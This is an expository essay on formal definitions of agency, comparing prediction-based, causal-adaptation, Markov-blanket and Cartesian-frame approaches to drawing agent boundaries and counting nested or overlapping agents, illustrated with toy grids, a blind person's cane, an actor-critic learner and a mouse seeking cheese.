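# How formal tests of agency draw boundaries and count agents in nested and overlapping systems

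## What a test of agency needs before it can count agents

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People are the usual example, but most writers also include animals, many include robots, and some include firms and nation states. This loose definition is adequate for ordinary talk, but it does not settle whether a thermostat, a bacterium or a school of fish is an agent. Over the past decade, researchers in computer science, biology and philosophy have proposed stricter definitions. A test of agency is a formal condition that a system must meet to count as an agent. One test depends on how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, another on how the system would respond if its actions had different effects, and others on how information flows through it.

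These tests are easiest to apply to a single system that is separate from its surroundings, but many agents are nested or overlapping. Two agents are nested when one is wholly a part of the other, as an employee is part of a firm. They overlap when they share some parts, whether or not one contains the other, as two committees do when one person sits on both. Such agents are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability, opens with a story in which a program starts seventeen instances of itself, and it is unclear whether the result is one agent or seventeen. Formal work has only recently addressed such cases. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) list half a dozen recent attempts to define individual agents and find none that formally considers collective ones.

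### Verdicts, boundaries and counts

A candidate is a set of parts proposed as a single agent. Judging a candidate means taking that set as given and assigning it a verdict or a score. Drawing a boundary means finding which parts belong to the agent and which belong to its surroundings. Counting means finding how many agents the whole system contains. Most tests only provide a way to judge candidates, so getting a count from them also requires a list of candidates and a rule for what to do when two overlapping candidates both pass.

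A toy system shows how much depends on the rule. It has three parts, a, b and c, and some test or other gives its seven possible candidates these scores:

| Candidate | a | b | c | ab | bc | ac | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

With a pass mark of 1.5, five candidates pass. Four counting rules, all of them reasonable, turn the same scores into four different answers:

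| Counting rule | Agents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Count every candidate that passes | a, b, ab, bc, abc | 5 |
| Count only the smallest (those with no other passing candidate inside them) | a, b | 2 |
| Take the best, strike out whatever overlaps it, and repeat | ab | 1 |
| Take the largest | abc | 1 |

Taking the best and taking the largest both give one agent, but the best excludes c and the largest includes it. Two people could therefore agree on the number of agents and still disagree about where the agent ends.

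The result also depends on the pass mark and the list of candidates, even when the scores stay the same. If the pass mark drops to 0.5, c passes on its own, and taking the best gives two agents, ab and c. If the list includes only single parts and the whole, taking the best gives abc. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, includes a version of taking the best in its definitions and calls it exclusion. The other tests leave the choice of rule open.

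### The problem of the many

Counting every candidate that passes gives far too many agents even for one person alone in a room, though it seems the least arbitrary of the four rules. The person minus a single atom at the surface of the skin walks, talks and plans as the person does, so a test that passes the person will also pass this slightly smaller candidate. The same is true if a different atom is removed, or both. Removing different combinations of just thirty loosely attached atoms gives more than a billion such candidates.

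Philosophers know this as the problem of the many. Peter Unger raised it in 1980, and Peter Geach published a closely related version the same year. Geach's version concerns Tibbles, a cat with a thousand hairs. Tibbles is a cat, Tibbles without the first hair is a cat, and so on for each hair, which makes 1,001 cats on the mat. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, first published in 1993, strengthened the case by supposing that the cat is shedding, so that each hair is loose and only questionably a part of it. Lewis noted that 1,001 is then an undercount, since one may leave out any combination of hairs, and the full count is a number with 302 digits.

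Unger concluded that there are no clouds, cats or people, because the ordinary concepts rest on presuppositions that nothing satisfies. Others accept that there are millions of people where we ordinarily count one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* reports an objection to this view from Hud Hudson that bears directly on agency. If millions of people stand where Charlie stands, they all raise their arms whenever Charlie does. Normally, when one person cannot act without another acting in the same way, at most one of them acts freely. So at most one of the millions is free, and nothing distinguishes that one from the rest.

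Lewis offered two replies and thought they worked best together. In the first, he treats the problem as indecision about words. Nobody has decided exactly which hairs the word "cat" covers, but every way of deciding leaves exactly one cat on the mat, so we can safely say there is one. In the second, he grants that all the candidates are cats but denies that we count by strict identity. "There is one cat on the mat" ordinarily means that the mat has a cat on it and that any others there are almost identical to that cat. This is true because any two of the candidates overlap almost completely.

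Any test of agency can count near-identical things as one, so that a person and the same person minus an atom don't count as two agents. This helps much less with nested agents. Lewis saw the limit in the case of a house with an attached garage. The house with the garage and the house without it have equal claim to be Fred's house, yet they differ too much to be almost identical. Lewis appealed instead to our indecision about which of them "house" refers to, since "Fred has one house" is true either way. A neuron and a brain differ much more than the two candidate houses do, and so do a and ab in the toy system. Appealing to indecision does not solve the problem in the toy system either, because "there is exactly one agent" is true under two of its counting rules and false under the other two.

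In a footnote, Lewis mentions another way of counting. If you draw both diagonals of a square and ask how many triangles there are, "four" is a fair answer, even though there are also four larger triangles, each half the square. On Lewis's reading, "four" means that there are four triangles, that no two of them overlap, and that every triangle overlaps at least one of the four. López de Sa (2014) makes this way of counting central in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, and it works for the garage as well as the cat. But more than one number can satisfy the formula. The two large triangles on either side of one diagonal do not overlap, and every triangle overlaps at least one of them, so "two" is also true. In the toy system, likewise, a and b together satisfy the formula, and so does ab alone. Counting by overlap avoids counting near-duplicates separately, but it does not determine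 whether to count a whole or its parts.

### Where the candidates come from

The list of candidates is also a choice. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)* (Burgess, 2018) uses promise theory, which describes a system as autonomous agents that make promises to one another. Burgess points out that an observer can, in principle, draw a line around any agents and treat them as a single "super-agent". Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom are three agents at the atomic scale and one at the molecular scale. Here the grain of the description, meaning its level of detail (such as neurons or whole persons), fixes the number before any test has run. Burgess thinks some lines are better motivated than others, and names common membership, mutual cooperation and chains of dependence as the usual bonds within a group. An arbitrary line yields only a candidate, which a test still has to judge.

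Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), starts with a dynamical system, a set of variables that change step by step under fixed laws, in which nothing is marked out as a thing. Its working definition of an agent is a distinguished entity that is contained in a strictly larger system and perceives, acts and pursues goals. The "problem of identity" is to say which patterns in the system are entities, where a pattern is a choice of some variables at some moments, together with their values. Fixed sets of variables would not work as entities, because living things replace their parts. Even a glider, a shape that travels across the grid of black and white cells in the Game of Life simulation, soon occupies none of the cells it started from.

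There are a great many patterns. Each variable at each moment either stays out of the pattern or takes one of its n possible values, so V variable-moments give (n + 1)^V − 1 patterns. Two on-off variables over three steps already yield 728. The trivial solution is to call every one of them an entity, half a glider plus half of some distant shape included. Biehl proposes instead that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Formally, however one cuts a pattern x into pieces x₁, …, x_k,

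p(x) > p(x₁) × … × p(x_k).

A soap bubble qualifies because half of it hardly ever occurs without the other half, but a monkey's leg together with a piece of tree trunk does not, because each often occurs without the other.

Biehl applied the criterion to two variables that never change and never influence each other, over three time steps. An observer would report two unchanging things, but the criterion returns eight entities for each possible history. It separates the two variables correctly, since no entity includes both. Within each variable, however, any two of the three moments form an entity, and so do all three together. This gives four overlapping entities per variable instead of the expected one, including one that skips the middle moment. All eight have the same score, one bit, so choosing the highest score doesn't narrow them down. Counting only the largest entities gives the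 expected two, while counting only the smallest gives six.

Biehl leaves open whether entities may overlap and suggests that a future theory could settle this with an axiom. This matters because Biehl's definition of what an entity perceives gives a unique answer only if two different entities with the same past never occur together, and the entities in these small systems violate that condition. The thesis also does not define goals, so its method identifies candidates for agency, and another test is needed to determine which of them are agents.

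### The prediction test

The prediction test, the most informative test for judging whether a single candidate is an agent, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. A system passes the prediction test if treating it as pursuing a goal predicts or compresses its behaviour better than treating it as a mechanism.

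Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They begin with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally short descriptions. The last example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network is more simply described as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a mechanism, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

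The calculation runs as follows. At each step the system receives an input and returns an output. The device hypothesis is a weighted mixture of rules that map the history so far directly to the next output. The agent hypothesis is a weighted mixture of goals. For each goal one works out the best actions in the given environment, and supposes that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise, averaging over values of ε. Let M_d and M_g be the probabilities that the device mixture and the agent mixture assign to the outputs that the system in fact produced. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

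P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Prediction and compression are equivalent here. A hypothesis that assigns probability M to a record can be used to encode that record in about −log₂ M bits, and each bit saved doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Under the agent hypothesis, it wants one of the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis needed 26 bits and the agent hypothesis 54 (18.01 and 37.48 in the paper's natural logarithms). When it went straight to a balloon, they needed 26 and 16 bits, which gives odds of roughly 900 to 1 for an agent. The test still favoured the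 agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps over a 36-step route.

The verdict can change with the kinds of agent the hypothesis allows. In one run, the triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. Accounting for this movement took 133 bits if the triangle was an agent with one fixed goal and 93 if it was a device, so it failed the test. When the hypothesis allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent figure fell to 44 bits and the triangle passed.

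A test needs the comparison with a device because a goal alone is too easy to find. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, in general in many ways, though an interpretation may be trivial. Jørgensen and colleagues give the simplest example. If an agent may be indifferent between all outcomes, then any system behaves optimally. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs, updating them and acting optimally on them, without comparing stances. This is stricter than requiring a goal that fits the outputs, but it too requires someone to have already picked out the system.

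The prediction test also depends on the observer's prior weights, which is why Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. If the device mixture includes every computable rule, weighted by length alone, one of those rules is a planning program with a goal written into it, so the agent hypothesis can never outscore the device hypothesis by more than the length of the planning program. Weighting rules by running time as well weakens this limit, but it can make everything look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty on goals to compensate. This is reasonable, though the observer must also choose the size of the penalty.

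### One agent or two

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", so their test applies only after someone has chosen a candidate. The test uses only the candidate's inputs and outputs, which are the same for a person and for that person minus one atom. The two therefore get equal scores, and even keeping only the highest-scoring candidate cannot separate them.

Applying the test to each candidate in turn does not produce a count either. In a grid with two triangles, the left one, the right one and the pair might each pass. These verdicts are about different records, and ranking them by bits would be a mistake, since a record of one triangle's moves is shorter than a record of both. The comparison is fair only if every hypothesis has to account for the whole record. Bayes' rule allows more than two hypotheses, so one can compare "two devices", "one agent that moves both triangles"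 and "two agents that move one each", with equal priors. Orseau and colleagues do not take this step, and the figures below are illustrative. Each total includes the bits needed to state the goals. An agent that moves one triangle can have goals only about where that triangle ends up.

| What the two triangles do | Two devices | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block each other in a corridor on the way to different balloons | 70 | 55 | 34 |
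| One holds a door open while the other goes through to a balloon | 70 | 35 | 60 |
| Go to different balloons and never meet | 70 | 35 | 34 |

In the corridor, a single planner would have sent one triangle round the other way, so the wasted steps count as errors under the one-agent hypothesis. The two-agent hypothesis scores 21 bits better, which is odds of about two million to one. At the door, the triangle that waits is not heading for any balloon, so no goal of its own predicts its moves, and the one-agent hypothesis scores 25 bits better. When the triangles never meet, the two hypotheses differ by only one bit, because one agent with the goal "left triangle at red, right triangle at blue" makes the same predictions as two agents with half of that goal each.

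So the prediction test can choose between one agent and two when the parts get in each other's way or make sacrifices for each other, but it has almost no evidence to use when they do neither. The result in the door example also depends on which goals an agent is allowed to have. If the waiting triangle's goal can be for the other triangle to reach its balloon, two agents explain the record about as well as one. The three hypotheses are also mutually exclusive. An observer who thinks that the pair and each triangle are all agents would have to add that hypothesis to the list and say what further behaviour it predicts.

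### The other tests

The remaining tests use criteria other than how well a goal predicts behaviour. The causal adaptation test, which *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts from Kenton and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Under the causal abstraction test of Jørgensen and colleagues, a group is one agent if a simpler model with a single decision-maker correctly predicts the results of interventions on the group. A system passes the coherence test if its choices could all come from one consistent set of preferences. Karl Friston marks off living things with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. It therefore defines a boundary before any judgement about goals. The information test, due to David Krakauer and colleagues, treats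 a set of parts as an individual to the degree that its past state carries information about its future state. Integrated information measures how much of a system's causal power over itself is lost when the system is cut into parts. It is the only one of these measures with its own rule for overlapping candidates.

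## A person with a tool

A blind person finds a kerb by touching it with a cane. The person has goals and the cane has none, so few people would deny that there is an agent here or claim that the person and the cane are two separate agents. People disagree about where the agent ends. It may end at the hand, which would make the cane a tool the agent uses, or at the tip of the cane. Markov blankets are the natural place to start, since Friston uses them to mark this kind of boundary.

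### Two blankets on one chain

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, for networks of variables that influence one another. Take a set of variables I (the inside), a set E (the outside) and a set B between them. B makes I independent of E, and so is a Markov blanket for I, if

P(I | B, E) = P(I | B).

*How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (Clark, 2017) explains that in a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

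For the cane, the simplest network is a chain in which the kerb affects the cane, the cane affects the hand and the hand affects the brain. Suppose that a kerb is present half the time and each link passes the signal on correctly nine times in ten. If we know nothing else, learning that a kerb is present raises the chance that the brain registers one from 50% to about 76%. If we know that the hand felt a jolt, the chance is 90%, and it stays at 90% whatever we then learn about the cane or the kerb. So the hand is a blanket, with the brain inside and the cane and kerb outside.

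Suppose we know what the cane did, but not what the hand felt. If the cane registered a knock, there is a 90% chance that the hand feels a jolt and an 82% chance that the brain registers a kerb. Neither figure changes when we learn whether a kerb was there. So the cane is a blanket too, with the brain and the hand inside. Friston counts a blanket as part of the system it encloses, as a membrane is part of a cell. By that convention, the agent ends at the hand if we take the hand as the blanket, and at the cane's tip if we take the cane.

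Choosing the smallest blanket, which Pearl called a Markov boundary, does not break the tie, because a blanket is smallest only for a given inside. The hand is the smallest blanket for the brain, and the cane is the smallest blanket for the brain and hand together. The number of boundaries also depends on how finely the system is divided into variables. A chain of n variables has n − 2 boundaries, one at each variable between the two ends, so describing the cane as a handle, a shaft and a tip raises the number from two to four.

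The brain also moves the hand, which swings the cane, so a person with a cane is not really a one-way chain. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, point out that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time. The hand's motion has two causes, a command from the brain and a push from the cane, and knowing an effect makes its causes informative about each other. If the hand jerked and the brain sent no command, the cane probably hit something. Knowing the hand's motion therefore no longer makes the brain and the cane independent.

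Friston's version of the blanket addresses this problem by dividing the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which the inside influences. Suppose what the hand feels depends directly on the cane but not on the brain, and what the hand does depends directly on the brain but not on the cane. Then the hand's sensory and active states together separate brain from cane, but only if we know their whole history, because the brain and the cane both carry traces of what the hand felt and did a moment ago. The same division works one link further out, with the cane's sweep as the active state and its vibrations as the sensory state. So the loop makes both boundaries harder to establish but gives no reason to prefer either.

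### Choosing among blankets

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy draws the mind's boundary inside the body. The mind begins where the sense organs deliver their signals and ends where the brain's motor signals arrive, mainly in the spinal cord. On this account, everything beyond the boundary, including the person's own hand, is a hidden cause that the brain has to infer. Hohwy accepts that such a mind could not tell a real kerb from a demon that produced the same nerve signals.

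Clark replies that blankets nest inside one another, from cells up to whole organisms, and shift as a creature grows or picks up new ways of acting. Which blanket we emphasise depends on what we want to explain. On this view, a physiologist who studies the nerves of the fingertips can correctly draw the line at the hand, while someone who studies how blind people find their way through a city can correctly draw it at the cane's tip.

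In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein propose a more definite criterion based on prediction error, the gap between what an agent expects to sense and what it senses. An agent survives by keeping this error low on average over a long time, and the boundary should enclose whatever the agent produces and maintains to do so. A spider's web falls inside because the spider continually rebuilds it and uses it to catch food. A cane that someone carries every day and keeps in repair would also fall inside, but a stick picked up to cross one stream would not.

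This criterion does settle whether the boundary falls at the hand or the tip, but it includes too much. Many blind people keep their furniture in fixed places so that they can avoid bumping into it. The arrangement lowers their prediction error over years, and they actively maintain it. The reasoning that puts the web inside the spider's boundary would therefore also put the furniture inside the person's.

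Facchin, who believes that minds do extend beyond the body, raises a more basic difficulty in *Extended predictive minds*. If blankets nest, we need a further criterion to pick one, and that criterion, rather than the blanket, determines the mind's boundary. Explanatory interest is a poor criterion, because studying only the hippocampus doesn't show that the mind is only the hippocampus. The definition of a blanket also presupposes an answer, since a blanket is always the blanket of some variables that we have already chosen. In his simulation of a "primordial soup" of particles, Friston first took the eight most densely coupled particles as the inside and then worked out their blanket. Some later methods try to identify blankets directly from the couplings, but Facchin notes that they still return many nested ones.

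A blanket need not even be a plausible boundary. Facchin considers a network that describes a person with depression, in which the direct causes might include losing a job or getting divorced. Those variables could then belong to the person's blanket, though nobody thinks a divorce is part of the boundary between a mind and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, attribute such results to confusion between two uses of the term. In statistics, a blanket is a tool for making inferences with a model. Friston's followers treat it as a physical boundary in the world, which requires further philosophical premises. A real boundary is not enough for agency either, since a rock also has a reasonably clear one, as *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out.

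### When the agent moves

The chain uses a single variable for the hand, wherever the hand is. A physical model would more naturally have a variable for each place at each moment. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that blankets fail in such a model.

A blanket is a fixed set of variables. If an agent stands still or moves along a predictable path, we can list the places it will occupy and enclose them. But suppose the person with the cane turns left on meeting a kerb and otherwise walks straight on. A set that covers both routes always includes some empty pavement, and a set that covers only one may miss the person. Finding out which way the person went doesn't help, because a blanket describes how the variables depend on one another before we know their values. Almost everything we would call an agent moves in response to what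 it meets. We could instead use variables that follow the agent, as the chain does, but we would have to locate the agent before we could build that model.

A commenter replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow, because a blanket can be any quantity computed from the physical state, not just a set of nodes in the original network. Such a quantity, for example the temperature of the person's skin, can separate inside from outside without telling us where the skin is. Demski accepted the reply and withdrew the argument, noting that it had assumed blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. The commenter granted that the simplest version of the blanket approach leaves out something about where the agent is.

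Demski also pointed out a problem with this concession. If the blanket can be any computed quantity, it no longer comes with arrows of cause and effect. Without those, it is hard to say which parts of the boundary are inputs and which are outputs, and an agent needs both. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records an exchange in which Demski saw no existing framework that would do better, but no reason one could not exist. The post also reports that three other researchers said they disagreed with the criticism.

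The wider notion leaves the choice of boundary more open for the cane than before. Both "the surface of the skin" and "the far end of whatever the hand is holding" are computable quantities. The second moves out to the cane's tip when the person picks it up and back to the fingers when they put it down.

### The extended mind

Philosophers had argued about such cases for years before anyone applied Markov blankets to them. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and David Chalmers claimed that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. Their argument rests on the parity principle, under which a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it plays a part in a task and we would count the same process as thinking inside the head.

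The main example in "The Extended Mind" is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He and Inga both hear about an exhibition. Inga recalls the museum's address, Otto looks it up in his notebook, and both set off. We would say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she recalled it. Otto carries the notebook everywhere, consults it easily and trusts what he has written, so it does for him what memory does for Inga. By the same reasoning, Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

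A similar argument applies to a cane, although it is used for sensing and not, like Otto's notebook, for storing information. A cat's whisker is a dead hair with no nerves, but nerve endings at its root respond when it bends, and we count it as part of the cat. A cane does much the same for a hand. If what matters is a part's function and not its origin, the person extends to the cane's tip. This argument is looser than the one about Otto, because the parity principle concerns thinking, and a whisker can be part of a cat's body without being part of its mind. Whether an agent's boundary should follow its body or its mind is a further choice.

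Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that coupling is not constitution, meaning that something can interact closely and constantly with a thinking system without being part of it. They illustrate this with a joke in which someone asks why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and the answer is that it was coupled to a mathematician. They say that telling parts from accessories requires a mark of the cognitive, something that distinguishes thinking from other processes. The mark they propose is that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while the entries in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to read them.

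Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil itself thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does, so the relevant question is whether the mathematician and pencil together form a thinking system. Someone who pictures a Venn diagram also seems to be thinking, even though the diagram is a symbol whose meaning comes from convention and it is used entirely in the head. Adams and Aizawa can allow for that case by requiring only that some of the meaning in a thought not come from convention.

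The comparison with neurons answers the joke, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is part of a system. Showing that requires knowing what makes something a part, and Facchin describes the classic debate as a stalemate. Some take a middle position, that we must mention tools to explain how people manage their tasks even though the tools are not parts of their minds. Defenders of this position and defenders of the extended mind can agree about every movement of the brain, the hand and the cane, so watching the person walk won't settle which side is right.

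### Cartesian frames

Another approach is to draw the boundary between agent and environment in several places and study how the resulting agents relate to one another. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) supplies the mathematics for this. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a resulting world to each pair. It is in effect a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Rows with identical entries count as one, and so do identical columns.

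Their running example is a driver who discovers a new road. The person with the cane fits the same pattern:

| With the cane | Kerb ahead | Level ground |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on | trips | arrives |
| Wait for help | late | late |
| Probe, then step | arrives | arrives |

Without the cane, the person has only the first two rows, and the columns stay the same. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent of the shorter table an additive subagent of the agent of the longer one, because adding options to the first gives the second. The reverse does not hold here, because the person without the cane cannot arrive when there is a kerb ahead.

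Their other kind of subagent is multiplicative, and its model is a player in a team. Suppose the cane is a folding one with a worn joint, so that it sometimes holds and sometimes folds when the person probes with it. If we draw the boundary at the hand, the behaviour of the cane belongs to the environment:

| At the hand | Holds, kerb | Holds, level | Folds, kerb | Folds, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
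| Probe | arrives | arrives | trips | arrives |
| Wait | late | late | late | late |

If we draw the boundary at the tip, each of the agent's options is a pair, such as "probe and hold". Of the four pairs, the two that involve waiting have the same results, so they merge into one. The three remaining rows are "arrives, arrives", "trips, arrives" and "late, late", which are the rows of the first table in a different order. The person who ends at the hand is a multiplicative subagent of the person who ends at the tip, because the person and the cane together determine which option the larger agent takes.

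The general definition covers both additive and multiplicative subagents. A frame C is a subagent of a frame D if C's agent plays some game whose outcome is one of D's options. Formally, there is a frame Z whose "worlds" are the options of D, and C is equivalent to the frame that results from playing Z and then D. In the additive case, Z has only one column, so C's agent picks from some of D's options. In the multiplicative case, every option of D is a possible outcome of Z, but reaching it may require other players. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation breaks down into a multiplicative step followed by an additive one.

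An additive subagent need not be physically smaller than the original agent. Someone who holds a cane but has promised never to use it has the same two rows as someone without a cane, so the person after the promise is an additive subagent of the person before it, though they still hold the cane. Multiplicative subagents correspond more closely to nested agents.

The tables also don't determine how many agents there are. By the same definition, the cane is a multiplicative subagent too, with the options "hold" and "fold" and the person in its environment. Swapping the rows and columns even makes the ground an agent that chooses between having a kerb and being level. A frame starts from the assumption that the thing whose options form the rows can choose freely among them. It describes what follows from treating something as an agent, and deciding whether to treat it as one requires a separate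 test.

### Who adapts to whom

The causal adaptation test can distinguish the person from the cane. Suppose someone swaps the cane for one that curves to the left. The same hand movement now brings the tip down in a different place, and the person, on discovering this, moves the hand differently. The person's policy therefore depends on what their actions achieve. The cane's only "actions" are the vibrations it passes to the hand. If the person reverses their usual response, stopping at faint vibrations and walking on at strong ones, the cane still vibrates as before. It therefore fails the test, at least if its maker is not part of the system. This conclusion does not extend to a tool that replans for itself.

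The test is less decisive about the person and cane together, because the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model has separate variables for the hand's movement and the cane's movement, only the hand's movement responds to a change in its effects, so the agent ends at the hand. But a model could have one variable for the path of the cane's tip and none for the hand. That path would also change if its effects changed, so the agent would extend to the tip.

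The prediction test gives a similar result. The mechanics of a light rod predict the cane's movements better than any goal does, so the cane fails on its own. The goal of reaching a shop without falling helps predict the movements of both the hand and the cane's tip, so the person and the person with the cane both pass. As with the two triangles, we cannot rank them by score. The coherence test cannot separate them either, since they make the same choices.

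### Boundaries and frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable, and that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. By a frame they mean a set of four commitments, rather than an option table: a boundary, a choice of causal variables for judging whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

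For the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which is very close to the cane example. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the person who acts and observes or with the surroundings. They add a machine learning example from Nan Jiang, in which a program uses a neural network to process what it observes. One can draw the program's boundary around the whole network or only the last few layers. Jiang showed that this choice affects quantities one might have taken for facts about the program, including which policy is optimal for it.

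Kenton and colleagues note that finding an agent in a causal model is "relative to a frame", meaning that it depends on the chosen variables, such as the path of the cane's tip. The result for the cane also depends on what counts as adapting. A cane vibrates differently on gravel and on concrete, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of policy does.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. It is strongest on goals and adaptation, where two observers can reach opposite verdicts about the same system. It is weaker on boundaries, because an observer who asks about the person and one who asks about the person with the cane are asking about different systems, so it is no surprise if their answers differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. That protects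 their general claim, but it leaves open whether the boundary is relative in any deeper sense than that observers can choose which system to ask about.

They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples do. Bohr's stick shows that more than one boundary is reasonable. It doesn't show that all boundaries are equally good, and nobody proposes one that includes the cane and leaves out the hand. Abel and colleagues themselves treat the selection of frames as an open problem, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible guide. For the cane, the tests give these results:

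| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | At the hand, the tip or any other link in the chain | No number, only a boundary for each chosen inside |
| Causal adaptation test | At the hand if hand and cane have separate variables, at the tip if one variable covers both | One in either model |
| Prediction test | At the hand or the tip | Two nested candidates pass |
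| Coherence test | At the hand or the tip | Two nested candidates pass |

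## An actor and a critic inside one learning program

A cane has no goals, so the only dispute about it was where a single agent ends. Some computer programs have two parts with different goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. An actor-critic program divides this work between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get high estimates from the critic, and the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates. Neither part aims to earn reward, but the whole program learns to earn it. One could reasonably count one, two or three agents here.

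The causal adaptation test is the most informative one for this case. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) motivate it in *Discovering Agents* with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as one chosen for the job, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. So the test depends on what a system would do if its actions had different effects.

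### The mouse and the cheese

A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up in the opposite square. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. Three object-level variables describe each trial: the mouse's choice (D), its position (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). D affects X, and X affects U.

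Each of these also has a mechanism variable, which represents how its value depends on its causes. The mechanism is the chance of slipping for X, the chance that the cheese is on the right for U, and the mouse's policy for D. The difference between object-level and mechanism variables is clearest when the trial repeats many times. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese in one trial, that changes an object-level variable and the mouse cannot adapt, but moving it in every trial changes a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about.

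If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The same sum for other settings shows how a mouse that has learned its surroundings would behave:

| Chance of slipping | Cheese on the right | Success going right | Success going left | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
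| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm turns such experiments into a diagram. To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. For the mouse, this gives one arrow to the policy from the chance of slipping and another from the cheese's location. The experimenter has to try enough settings, because the policy changes only when the best choice does. Raising the chance of slipping from 25% to 40%, for example, would show no effect, because the mouse should still go right.

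The mouse adapts to both mechanisms, but it wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means of getting it. The algorithm separates these two kinds of goal by marking some arrows as terminal. An arrow from a variable's mechanism to a policy is terminal if the policy still responds to that mechanism when nothing else depends on the variable, but stops responding when the agent's choice has no effects. If the mouse were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the chance of slipping on the ice, so the arrow from that mechanism is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese's location is terminal because nothing in the model already depends on getting the cheese, and the mouse would stop responding to the location only if its choice no longer affected where it went.

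A second algorithm then identifies the agents. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to the variable's mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves that mechanism. A utility is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through a chain, get the same colour, and each colour represents one agent. The mouse's choice and the cheese share a colour, so the algorithm finds one agent. In a row of falling dominoes, no mechanism responds to any other, so it finds none.

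This colouring rule lets the test count agents, which the prediction test cannot do. But because every decision gets exactly one colour, two agents in the same model never share a decision, and the algorithm needs two models to find both a whole and its parts.

### What the algorithms assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together identify the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. Three are fairly technical: experimenters can make any variable respond to its causes in any way, an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, and terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions. The other two matter more for counting agents. Every agent plays a best response in every situation, meaning a policy that maximises its expected utility when the other agents' policies are held fixed. Each agent's decisions must also connect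 to its own utilities and to no other agent's.

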